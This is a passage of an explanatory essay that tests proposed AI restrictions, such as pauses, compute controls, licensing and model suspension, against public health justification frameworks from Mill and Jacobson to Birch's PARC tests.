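# Applying public health justification tests to restrictive AI safety measures

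## How public health justifies restrictions, and which AI measures are at issue

Public health ethics is the branch of applied ethics that covers what a state may do to protect the health of a whole population, especially when it may quarantine people, require vaccination or close businesses. Writers in the field have developed justification tests, which are conditions that a restriction must meet to be permissible. Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence raise a similar question. If a state may quarantine a traveller who might be infected, may it, on the same grounds, stop a company from training or releasing a model that might be dangerous?

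In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), Justice John Marshall Harlan described an apparently healthy American who reaches port on a ship that has had yellow fever or cholera aboard. In some circumstances, officials may hold the passenger on the ship or in a quarantine station until a careful inspection shows that the danger of spread has gone. They don't have to prove that the passenger is infected, because exposure is enough. Harlan's example is an easy one because doctors knew the disease, the ship had carried it, and an inspection would end the detention. Much of the disagreement about restricting a suspect AI model is over whether similar conditions hold.

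### Why the ethics of doctor and patient did not fit

Governments had powers to restrict people for the sake of public health long before public health ethics became a distinct field. Kass (2001), in *An Ethics Framework for Public Health*, notes that Massachusetts passed laws in 1701 for isolating smallpox patients and quarantining ships. MacDonald, in an introduction to public health ethics, dates the field to the late 1990s and reports that hardly anyone used the term before 2000.

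Until then, health officials who wanted moral guidance had to borrow it from medicine. Modern medical ethics developed in the 1960s and 1970s in response to research that had wronged its subjects and to patients who wanted to be told the truth or to refuse treatment. Informed consent became the remedy. The standard textbook principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice, which were meant to rank equally. *The ethics of community water fluoridation* (Patel, Patrick and Dyer, 2025) observes that in practice people often treat autonomy as first among equals.

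That ranking is hard to apply to a whole population. A town, for example, cannot fluoridate water only for the residents who agreed to it. Sandor Demeter, a public health physician, gives a starker example in Healthy Debate's *Finding the balance between public health ethics and medical ethics*: patients may refuse treatment even if it would save their lives, but if they have infectious tuberculosis, the state may respond by isolating them by force. Medical codes that mention such measures at all present them as permitted exceptions. Kass thought this left officials without guidance in most situations. Worse, it could suggest to them and to the public that public health is the only branch of health care allowed to break the rules whenever safety is at stake. She wanted a framework partly as a "code of restraint".

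The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* gives a more philosophical account of the difference, based on four characteristics: public health is a collective good, it focuses on prevention, promoting it often takes government action, and it is oriented towards outcomes. Prevention matters most for the comparison with AI because it means that officials act before the harm occurs, often on people who are well.

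Public health powers also apply to businesses. In The Hastings Center's *Public Health Ethics and Law*, Lawrence Gostin and Lindsay Wiley include business regulation and professional licensing among the ordinary legal tools of public health, and they accept that sanitary rules may limit freedom of contract and the use of property. So AI measures are not outside this tradition merely because they fall mainly on companies.

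### The frameworks, from Mill to the intervention ladder

Most later writers start from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who defended what philosophers now call the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that only preventing harm to others can justify coercing a person. A person's own good, Mill wrote, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The principle separates good reasons for coercion from bad ones, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or how much the coercion must help. Mill allowed the state to act before harm occurs. In his view, a newspaper may print that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a speaker who says the same to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house, even if the mob has not yet hurt anyone.

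Harlan used the ship passenger as an illustration in a case about vaccination. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. The vaccine was free and the penalty for refusing was five dollars. Jacobson refused. He offered to prove that vaccination often injured people, that nobody could tell in advance whom it would injure, and that it had made him very ill as a child. The trial court would not hear the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine, with two justices dissenting.

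Harlan based the state's power on a community's right to defend itself against an epidemic. A court could strike down a health law only if the law had "no real or substantial relation" to protecting health, or plainly invaded constitutional rights. He left the choice between rival medical theories to the legislature, and quoted with approval a New York decision that a legislature may act on a common belief even though science may later show the belief to be wrong. Judges could still step in where officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required, and he gave the example of an adult whose health would make vaccination cruel. Jacobson's lawyers had also complained that a person injured by the vaccine got no compensation, but the Court did not address this.

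The justices could look back on about a century of smallpox vaccination, so the case should not be read as permission to act on a guess. According to a long footnote in the ruling, 1.77 per cent of vaccinated residents in one German town caught smallpox during the epidemic of 1870–71, compared with 46.3 per cent of those who had been neither vaccinated nor previously infected.

International law has a stricter counterpart. In spring 1984, according to the *Siracusa Principles* from AAICJ, an American association of jurists, 31 experts met in Siracusa, Italy, to work out when a state may limit the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The UN issued the result as the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). Where the treaty allows only "necessary" limits, a limit must rest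 on a ground that the treaty recognises, answer a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The state may use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, and it carries the burden of justification, which Harlan had more or less placed on the challenger.

Public health is one of the recognised grounds for limiting rights, and it covers measures against injury as well as disease. Public safety is another, and probably fits AI better. A separate part of the Siracusa Principles deals with public emergencies, in which a state suspends rights rather than merely limiting them. The test there is stricter: each measure must answer an actual or imminent danger, and "an apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. A government that used emergency powers to halt AI development because of forecasts would struggle to meet that test. The ordinary rules on limiting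 rights contain no such wording.

The frameworks of the early 2000s are works of ethics rather than law. Kass proposed six questions for any public health programme:

1. What are its goals, in terms of less illness or fewer deaths?
2. How effective is it at reaching them?
3. What are its known or potential burdens?
4. Can officials reduce those burdens, or use an alternative?
5. Will they carry it out fairly?
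6. How can they fairly balance its benefits and burdens?

The order of the questions matters. Kass wrote that if no data support a programme's assumptions, the analysis can stop at the second question and the programme should not go ahead. A heavier burden requires better evidence. She also asked for a larger expected benefit where one group bears the burden and another gets the protection, as with the quarantined traveller. For the sixth question she relied on fair procedures, including public hearings for very burdensome programmes. She held that dissenters should be heard but should not have a veto.

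Upshur (2002), a Canadian physician and ethicist, named four principles in *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention*: harm, least restrictive means, reciprocity and transparency. Martinho, Santa-Rosa and Silvestre (2022), in *Where the public health principles meet the individual*, stress that an intervention must satisfy all four, and they describe how Upshur later applied them to quarantine during the SARS outbreak. The harm principle comes from Mill. Under least restrictive means, "more coercive methods should be employed only when less coercive methods have failed" (Upshur, quoted in NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework*, 2016). Transparency means that everyone with a legitimate stake has a part in the decision.

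The distinctive requirement is reciprocity, which means that people who bear a burden for the benefit of others, such as those in quarantine, have a claim to help and compensation. Writing about COVID-19 in Healthy Debate, Demeter cites payments for wages, rent and small businesses as examples.

The fullest list of tests dates from the same year. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, began with nine broad moral considerations, among them producing benefits, preventing harm, respecting liberty, protecting privacy and keeping promises. Often these point the same way. For cases where the aims of public health collide with the rest, they proposed five conditions:

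- Effectiveness: the restriction will probably reduce the harm it is aimed at.
- Proportionality: the probable benefits outweigh the moral and practical costs.
- Necessity: no less morally troubling measure would achieve the same goal. If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works, officials may not detain them instead.
- Least infringement: officials carry out the measure they have chosen so as to limit liberty, privacy and other claims as little as possible.
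- Public justification: those who restrict give their reasons openly, especially to the people affected, and in terms those people could in principle accept.

They applied the conditions to HIV screening and found that screening donated blood easily meets them, while screening the whole of society does not, whether it is compulsory or voluntary. They did not think any algorithm could settle all such conflicts, and they also recommended comparing a new situation with a case on which moral opinion has more or less settled, then asking which similarities and differences matter. Comparing an AI model with a ship in quarantine uses this method.

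The last framework comes from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics. In *Public health ethical issues* (2007), a Council working party argued that doing nothing is not neutral and also needs justification, and that the state may step in where an industry neglects its responsibilities and puts the population's health at significant risk. The Council's intervention ladder ranks policies by how intrusive they are. In the summary by Patel and colleagues, the lowest rung is doing nothing or merely monitoring. The next rungs are providing information, enabling choice, and guiding choice through policy changes or through incentives and disincentives. The top rungs are restricting and eliminating choice. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* (ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues, 2010) states that the more intrusive a programme is, the more benefit it must create.

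In 2022, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics adapted the ladder for COVID-19 in *Responding to public health threats*. The top rung includes stay-at-home orders and bans on visits to care homes, and the next rung down includes proof of vaccination for international travel. Decision-makers choose a rung by weighing the nature and degree of the harm, the certainty of the evidence, the intrusiveness of the measure and the views of those affected. They can also combine rungs, and the Council expected the most effective policies to do so.

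In the table, "yes" means a framework contains the test in full, and "partly" means it contains a weaker or narrower version or treats the matter as one factor among several.

| Framework | Harm principle | Effectiveness | Necessity | Least infringement | Proportionality | Public justification | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill, 1859 | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| U.S. Supreme Court, *Jacobson*, 1905 | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
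| UN Economic and Social Council, Siracusa Principles, 1984 | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Kass, 2001 | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Upshur, 2002 | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Childress and colleagues, 2002 | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2007 | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

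Some of these entries are judgement calls. Upshur, for instance, has no separate proportionality test, but Martinho and colleagues read his principle of least restrictive means as one. The Siracusa Principles get a "partly" for reciprocity because they provide for compensation only after an emergency, and only for people who suffered injustice.

The choice of framework can change whether a restriction counts as justified. A restriction that ruined a few firms without compensation might satisfy all five conditions of Childress and colleagues and still fail Upshur's. People who agree on a framework may still disagree about a case. Ten Have and colleagues compared six frameworks to see whether they could help with programmes against obesity, and found that most lacked concrete criteria for resolving the important conflicts. The meanings of necessity and proportionality are also disputed.

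### The four AI measures

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Deployment means putting the finished model to use. A company can keep the model on its own machines and let customers send requests to it, or publish the numbers so that anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy.

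Both stages take computing power, or "compute". Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips are expensive physical objects in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so a government can count them far more easily than it can track software or ideas.

A pause halts the development of more capable models for a set time or until certain conditions are met. It restricts the developers of frontier models, including any who have done nothing wrong, and usually leaves existing models in service. It is meant to prevent a harm that nobody has yet seen, in which a developer builds a system able to do serious damage, by its own actions or in the hands of a malicious user, before anyone knows how to detect or control the danger. The time gained is supposed to go into safety research and rules.

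Compute controls limit or monitor the chips and computing power used to train or run AI. They apply to chip makers, data centre owners and the developers they supply. A mild version requires companies to report very large training runs. A severe one bans sales to certain buyers or caps the computing power a single project may use. The aim is to keep dangerous models from being built in secret, or by people who would ignore a rule addressed to them directly. Reporting belongs near the bottom of the Nuffield Council's ladder and a cap near the top, so a single verdict on all compute controls is unlikely to be very useful.

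Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain models. The regulator might require test results, or proof that the model could not be stolen, and could refuse permission if these were inadequate. Licensing is meant to prevent the release of a model that no outsider has checked, such as one that would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, whereas the Siracusa Principles require the state to justify limiting a right. Both requirements can apply at once, since the state may have to defend the licensing law and the developer the individual model, but they are easy to confuse.

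Model suspension is an order withdrawing a model that is already in use, because of a harm that came to light, or that officials came to suspect, after release. It stops the developer from offering the model and everyone else from using it, including customers who have built their work around it. Of the four measures, it is closest to the case of Harlan's traveller, because it singles out a particular suspect and could end with an inspection. Like a quarantine imposed after the passengers have landed, it can also come too late. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people may already have copies that an order to the developer will not retrieve.

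### Three views of the comparison

Wagner and colleagues have proposed using public health ethics for AI, but hardly anyone has tested a measure such as a pause or a licence against the full set of conditions, including effectiveness and necessity. None of the frameworks above was written with AI in mind, so anyone who claims that a pause "passes" or "fails" them is usually extending the framework, not reporting a conclusion that Kass, Upshur, or Childress and colleagues reached.

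There are three views on whether the tests support restricting frontier AI. The first is that they do, because the people at risk never agreed to it, the damage could be enormous and permanent, and public health authorities have never waited for certainty before closing a port. The second is that the same tests count against pauses and broad controls, because nobody has shown that these would work or that something milder would not, and they would forfeit every benefit the delayed models would have brought. The third is that the comparison itself fails, because Harlan's inspectors knew what cholera was and how it travelled, while nobody knows anything comparable about a model that does not yet exist, so the tests cannot be applied.

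## What necessity, least restriction and proportionality require

Whether an AI measure passes the justification tests depends a good deal on how strictly one reads them. Childress and colleagues, who wrote the fullest list of tests, disagreed among themselves about this. In a footnote, they call necessity probably the most controversial of their five conditions and report that some of the ten authors found the word too strong. All ten wanted to rule out a purely utilitarian approach, which would let officials impose any restriction that works and does more good than harm.

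### The five conditions

The effectiveness test requires a probable benefit, so officials don't need proof that a policy will work. But a policy with little chance of reaching its goal fails the test, however serious the danger.

The debate over testing pregnant women for HIV shows how new evidence can change the result. Childress and colleagues argue that proposals for mandatory testing made before there was an effective treatment failed all five conditions. Researchers then found that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission from mother to baby, and the debate became mainly about whether to require testing in high-risk communities or offer voluntary testing to every pregnant woman.

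Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, gives isolating someone for days because of a common cold as a clear example of a disproportionate measure, since a cold is cheap to treat and poses little risk to anyone. Evidence can settle how large the benefits and burdens of a measure are likely to be, but not how much a loss of privacy matters compared with a number of illnesses avoided. Childress and colleagues thought that nobody could set such weights before considering a particular case.

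When a milder measure might work, the necessity condition in Childress and colleagues puts a fairly light burden of proof on those who favour coercion. They need a good-faith belief that coercion is necessary, backed by reasons they can support. In many contexts, they don't have to try milder measures first and show that these failed. Upshur's principle of least restrictive means is stricter on this point. Neither text is about AI, but the difference would be large for an AI pause. Read literally, Upshur's principle would require a government to try something like licensing first and show that it failed, while Childress and colleagues would let it impose the pause if it had good reasons to expect licensing to fail.

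Least infringement applies to the measure officials have already chosen. If that measure breaches confidentiality, for example, they should disclose only the information the goal requires, and only to those who need it. A health department that has to warn a patient's contacts fails this condition if it publishes the patient's name.

An order fails public justification if it is secret or if the people it affects could not accept its stated reasons even in principle. In rare cases, however, officials may temporarily withhold some information, for instance because of national security or because the data are still unreliable. Childress and colleagues also wanted public accountability, a broader requirement that officials seek the views of those affected while they are still drafting the policy.

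A measure has to meet all five conditions. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, compare them to the needs of a plant, which dies without water even if it has plenty of sun. The nearest legal equivalent is strict scrutiny, the test U.S. courts apply when a law restricts a fundamental liberty. The government must show that it has a compelling interest, that its methods are strictly necessary and that it has chosen the least restrictive alternative. This test is much harder to pass than the standard Harlan applied to Jacobson's vaccination fine.

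### Whether necessity and least infringement differ, and how to rank restrictions

Allen and Selgelid argue that the list contains only four distinct conditions, because necessity and least infringement are logically equivalent. If a measure passes necessity, no equally effective alternative is less morally objectionable. A version of the measure that infringed less and worked equally well would be such an alternative, so none can exist, and the measure also passes least infringement.

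Childress and colleagues hint at a way to distinguish the two conditions, in which necessity concerns the kind of measure (a tax instead of a ban, say) and least infringement concerns its degree. Allen and Selgelid reply that kind and degree can't be cleanly separated, because a tax of 1,000,000 per cent on sugary drinks would produce a $30,000 drink and amount to a ban. A tax is also not always milder than a ban. A 20 per cent tax levied only in the poorest districts might reduce obesity exactly as much as a nationwide ban on large sugary drinks, but the ban could be the lesser wrong because it would not single out the people who are already worst off.

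Those who argue that necessity and least restriction are the same condition are probably right about the logic, and they accept that stating a condition twice does no harm in itself. Listing both still has some use as a checklist, because an official who asks only whether a licence is necessary may forget to check whether it has to cover small laboratories as well as large ones.

The tax and the ban raise the harder problem of how to tell which of two restrictions is lighter. Byskov distinguishes two readings of the rule that officials should use the least restrictive means. On the quantitative reading, the least restrictive measure is the one that leaves people the most options. An order that keeps an infected man away from work is therefore less restrictive than one that keeps him away from both work and his friends. On the qualitative reading, restrictiveness depends on whether a measure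 takes away freedoms that matter, such as access to health care. Byskov treats the Nuffield Council's intervention ladder as an example of the quantitative reading, because each rung interferes more than the one below it and the top rung removes all choice.

Byskov defends the qualitative reading with the capability approach, which measures well-being by what people are actually able to do and be. Counting options treats a vaccination subsidy as interference, although it gives poor people a choice they didn't have before. It also gives the freedom to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid as much weight as the freedom to look after one's children. And it misses differences between people, because isolation restricts a disabled person who depends on relatives for care far more than someone who can manage alone. A defender of counting could answer that officials should compare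 options only after taking fairness, effectiveness and everything else into account. Byskov replies that this concedes the point, because the other values would then come first.

The weakness of the qualitative reading is that somebody has to decide which freedoms matter. Byskov suggests that a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions might take away no valuable choice, but people who enjoy the drinks may well disagree. He also expects supporters of the quantitative reading to prefer awareness campaigns to a ban even where the campaigns are less effective. Some libertarians may have that preference, but the conditions of Childress and colleagues don't support it, at least as Allen and Selgelid read them, because those conditions compare only equally effective measures.

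This debate was not about AI, but the two readings could lead to different rankings of AI measures. A pause stops a few companies from doing one kind of work and leaves everyone else's current tools in place. Requiring cloud providers to monitor what all their customers compute would forbid almost nothing, but it could take away privacy that people value highly. The monitoring is less restrictive if we count the options each measure removes, but someone who considers which freedoms are at stake could reasonably prefer the pause.

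### When the more restrictive measure also works better

Necessity compares only equally effective measures, which limits it more than it may seem to. Allen and Selgelid give the example of an education campaign that brings 10 units of benefit and 1 of burden, and a quarantine that brings 20 of benefit and 10 of burden. The campaign brings more benefit per unit of burden, but only half as much benefit overall. Because the two aren't equally effective, necessity as Childress and colleagues state it doesn't favour either.

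Allen and Selgelid reached this point through a dispute about banning trans fats. David Resnik had argued in 2010 that such bans may fail the necessity condition, because education and labelling might work just as well, and that governments should wait for evidence. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would very probably die during the wait. Allen and Selgelid regard those deaths as a real loss, in the form of a foregone benefit, but one that the necessity condition leaves out because it covers only the burdens a measure itself causes. They also doubt that the burden of proof should rest on those who want the restriction, since anyone who says that labelling would work as well as a ban ought to have evidence for that too.

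They add that the condition should apply only where officials are choosing one measure for one specific goal. Quarantine slows the spread of a disease and extra medicine helps those who already have it, so neither makes the other unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a licence that screens AI models before release does not remove the need for a power to suspend a model later found to be dangerous.

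In *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu (2023) points out that the least restrictive alternative is always relative to a given goal. This creates a problem when measures differ in effectiveness, because more restriction usually saves more lives in a pandemic. A ban on all contact with friends and family, for example, will save more people than a limit on contact. If the goal is simply to prevent deaths, each tighter rule can be defended as necessary, and the principle sets no stopping point.

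An example with made-up figures shows how much depends on the goal. Suppose the risk of some AI disaster is 10 in 1,000 if the government does nothing, and the government can choose one of three measures. The units of burden are arbitrary.

| Measure (invented figures) | Remaining risk per 1,000 | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Reporting duty | 8 | 1 |
| Licence with testing | 4 | 3 |
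| Pause | 3 | 8 |

If the goal is a risk of at most 5 in 1,000, the reporting duty isn't enough. The licence and the pause both meet the goal, but the licence is less burdensome, so it is the necessary measure and the pause fails the necessity test. If the goal is at most 3 in 1,000, only the pause meets it, so the pause becomes the necessary measure even though the facts are the same. A minister who sets the goal at 3 has in effect chosen the pause, and could truthfully say that no milder measure would meet the goal.

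Whether proportionality prevents this depends on which options are compared. Suppose people would accept 2 units of burden for each 1 in 1,000 taken off the risk. The pause removes 7 in 1,000, which is worth 14 units to them, and imposes a burden of 8, so it looks proportionate compared with doing nothing. The licence removes 6 in 1,000, which is worth 12 units, and imposes a burden of only 3. Moving from the licence to the pause therefore adds 5 units of burden to remove one more in 1,000, which is worthwhile only for people who would accept more than 5 units for that reduction. Hardly anyone would if the disaster were small enough, but many people might if it were human extinction.

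Some of the other frameworks leave room for judgement here. Kass requires the less burdensome option only if it doesn't significantly reduce the benefits, so she could choose the licence even with a goal of 3, if the difference between 3 and 4 is not significant. Allen and Selgelid would go further and drop the pass-or-fail test. They suggest that a measure is more acceptable the better it does on each condition, and that strength on one can make up for weakness on another. That deals better with uncertainty, but it gives up the ability to firmly reject a measure that merely does more good than harm, which Childress and colleagues wanted to keep.

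Savulescu bases the limit on what the state may demand of each person. He starts from the duty of easy rescue: if you can save a drowning child and would only muddy your clothes, you must. A government is most justified in compelling people when the burden on them is small and the benefit to others is large. Applied to COVID-19, this principle may favour restricting some groups and leaving the rest free. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* (Cameron, Williams and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper that Savulescu co-wrote, draws on a model in which the UK would have had about 470,000 deaths over 15 months with no restrictions, but about 47,000 if people over 50 sharply reduced their contacts while younger people mixed normally.

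According to Savulescu, locking down every age group would have saved still more lives in the model, but he doubts that the extra restriction was justified. Roughly 0.004 per cent of infected people aged 20 to 24 died, compared with 7 per cent of those over 85. People over 50 would have given up liberty largely to protect themselves, whereas the young would have given it up mostly to protect others and lost schooling as well.

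The modelling is weak evidence for what governments should have done. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that it left out lasting illness and the risk that more infections would produce new variants. Savulescu says it is an open question how well a selective policy could have protected older people who live with younger ones.

A policy that singles out a group may also be discriminatory, and Savulescu uses a four-part test from British human rights law to judge whether it is. The objective must be important enough to justify limiting a right. The measure must be rationally connected to the objective, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. In 1900, after a suspected plague death in San Francisco's Chinatown, the authorities moved white residents out and blockaded Chinese residents inside. The blockade fails this test because ethnicity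 had no rational connection to the spread of plague. Savulescu admits that his own age-based policy has difficulty meeting the requirement to go no further than necessary, since other strategies were available.

Most proposals for restricting AI are selective in this sense, because they apply to developers of frontier models and not to ordinary software companies. Whether a restriction counts as an easy rescue would then depend on how much those developers, and the people waiting for their products, would lose. But Savulescu also allows that the state might impose large burdens for very large benefits in a very grave emergency. If an AI disaster would be as bad as some researchers fear, easy rescue may set no firm limit on a pause.

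### Birch's PARC tests

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes the choice of goal explicit. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, Birch (2024) holds that a state facing an urgent and credible threat of grave harm should take proportionate precautions, and he divides proportionality into four tests, to be applied in order. These PARC tests come from his book on beings whose capacity to feel is uncertain, such as crabs, unresponsive patients and possibly AI systems.

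1. Permissibility-in-principle. Could the measure be acceptable in any circumstances, given a society's shared values? Measures that violate absolute rights, such as the rights against torture and slavery, drop out here. Measures that limit other rights, including freedom of movement, stay in for further discussion.
2. Adequacy. Does the measure do enough? It must bring the risk down to an acceptable level. If nothing can, it must achieve the best reduction that any permissible option offers.
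3. Reasonable necessity. Does it avoid harms and costs beyond those reasonably needed for adequacy? In 2018 the European Union banned three pesticides linked to the collapse of bee colonies. A ban on all synthetic pesticides would have gone further than that threat seemed to require.
4. Consistency. Does it fit with how the state treats other risks, and with its other current policies? A measure may break with precedent if there are good reasons. But it should not create a new threat so serious that the state would have grounds to undo it.

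In discussing permissibility, Birch says that restricting research, as a pause would, doesn't violate anyone's right to life, even if it may foreseeably mean losing medical breakthroughs. The lost breakthroughs still count against the restriction in the later tests.

Adequacy is the main addition to the five conditions of Childress and colleagues. In the invented example, the reporting duty is effective because it lowers the risk from 10 to 8, but inadequate if people will accept no more than 5. Birch insists that the acceptable level is a value judgement, so he wants randomly chosen citizens to set it, with experts estimating the risk.

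The second half of the adequacy test can be very demanding. If people would accept a risk of no more than 2 in 1,000, none of the invented measures lowers the risk enough, so the only adequate one is whichever lowers it most, which is the pause. Reasonable necessity can't then rule out the pause, whether its burden is 8 or 80, because that test removes only the burdens that adequacy doesn't require. Only permissibility or consistency could still block it, unless people reconsidered the level of risk they would accept. The outcome therefore depends heavily on Birch's expectation that people will bear in mind that ordinary life involves tolerating risks, such as those of driving.

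He applies the tests to strict border closures, in which a country shuts out all non-citizens and makes returning citizens quarantine in an approved facility. Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders to foreigners on 19 or 20 March 2020. The British government's scientific advisers had described closing the border completely as "draconian".

The closures pass the first test, because neither the right to travel nor the right to return home is absolute. The worry about adequacy was that borders would have to reopen before a vaccine arrived, so closing them would only postpone the epidemic. Birch answers that this is a reason to combine closures with preparations such as more hospital and testing capacity. He finds it plausible that a package with closures would reduce the risk at least as well as any package without them. Reasonable necessity is harder to establish, because closures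 seem to have worked early on, but it is less clear that they still helped once the virus was spreading inside a country. Australia also capped arrivals to match the capacity of its quarantine hotels, and Birch leaves open whether it could have let some citizens isolate at home instead. On consistency, he counts food shortages in countries that depend on imports as a possible new threat, but not a delayed epidemic, because that is the original threat postponed.

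School closures are a more difficult case. The UK shut its schools on 20 March 2020, for about three months, to push R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1. Education is an important right but not an absolute one, so closures are permissible in principle. Nobody thought closures alone would be adequate. Official modellers estimated that they would cut R by 10 to 20 per cent, and said they did not know how likely that was to bring it below 1. The modellers could still be confident that a package with closures would do at least as well as one without, which is enough for the second half of the adequacy test. Reasonable necessity favours closing as little of each school as possible. But in January 2021, with schools already shut, the advisers put R between 0.7 and 1.1, which left no room for even a partial reopening.

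A precaution may itself be a grave threat. Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued in 2021 that school closures exposed children to lost learning, isolation, worse mental health and abuse, and that a precautionary approach would therefore keep schools open. Birch thinks this objection would have been very strong against a plan that modellers at Imperial College London set out in March 2020, under which schools would have closed for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. The objection is weaker against one or two closures, since a good recovery programme could make up much of the long-term damage, though it could not undo abuse that had already happened.

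When acting and not acting both carry terrible risks, Birch advises looking for a response that is proportionate to both and, if there isn't one, deciding which risk is worse. The British government made different decisions about schools at different times. When it locked the country down in November 2020, it kept them open for the children's sake, but in January 2021, with the more transmissible Alpha variant spreading, it closed them again.

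The consistency test can also mislead unless predicted side effects get the same scrutiny as the original danger. Early in 2020 the UK's advisers feared that suppressing the virus would lead to a huge wave once restrictions ended, and they treated this as a reason not to try. Birch calls this almost certainly an overreaction. The advisers changed their advice after modelling showed how their own strategy would affect hospital admissions.

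Birch declines to say whether either kind of closure was proportionate, because he thinks the public should decide. His critics want the tests to give more guidance. In a commentary on the book, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion, which can lead to different policies, and a fuller explanation of why the framework's recommendations differ between cases. For example, a panel that most feared hospitals collapsing would close the schools, and one that most feared lasting harm to children would keep them open, even if both applied the four tests carefully.

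## The case that the tests support restricting frontier AI

Some calls to restrict frontier AI have come from health professionals. In 2023, Frederik Federspiel and other doctors and public health experts called in *BMJ Global Health* for a halt to work on self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI) until governments had effective rules for it. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) proposed a role for health professionals modelled on the physicians' campaign against nuclear war.

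Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former health administrator and a minister in three British governments, argued for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Hunt doesn't use the justification tests. He cites warnings from AI executives, the head of MI5 and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earlier agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's countries have ratified. He also credits Britain with regulating in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the 1990s, before the technology had fully materialised. But the first IVF birth was in 1978, and the British law of 1990 created a body to license clinics, so the example supports licensing a technique that already worked, which is a milder measure than a moratorium.

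A case that does rest on the tests has to draw on other writers, mainly the mathematician Olle Häggström and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Neither set out to apply public health ethics, so matching their arguments to the tests means extending those arguments.

### A few firms and eight billion people

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Häggström argues that Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, the stakes are vastly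 greater, and the driver at least asked the passengers.

The taxi example makes refusal look easier than it is, because the jump gains only five minutes. The same jump might be reasonable in an ambulance carrying a dying patient. But the point about asking still applies, because people in a boat under the bridge can't agree to the jump as the patient can.

Häggström's closest precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know that when they went ahead with the test and took the risk on everyone's behalf.

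In *On Liberty*, Mill writes that "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public is enough to bring conduct under morality or law. His harm principle can therefore apply to a developer even if its model has not hurt anyone yet.

The developer has a better answer in appealing to the word "definite". Mill thought that governments were far more likely to abuse their power to prevent wrongs than their power to punish them, because they can represent almost any legitimate act as making some offence easier. They can also represent almost any act as imposing some risk. Häggström acknowledges this even though it counts against his own side. He notes that crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. If every risk imposed without permission were a harm, the state could forbid anything,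 so a risk has to pass some threshold to count.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He doesn't rest his case on this calculation, because philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not stop AI development if its risk of causing extinction were below 2 per cent, a limit he calls his Faust parameter. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit, but he judges the current risk to be in double digits and far above anything he would accept.

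He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the models are alike, surviving the first few releases is some evidence that the next is safe, and the total risk is lower. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without catastrophe, but one safe release is little evidence that a long series of increasingly capable models would be safe.

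A risk near 10 per cent would far exceed any threshold that permits ordinary driving, so the harm principle would apply. Whether the evidence supports such an estimate is a separate dispute.

Even then, the principle only permits the state to consider a restriction, which must still pass the other tests. Mill warned that although only "damage, or probability of damage" to others can justify interference, it does not always do so.

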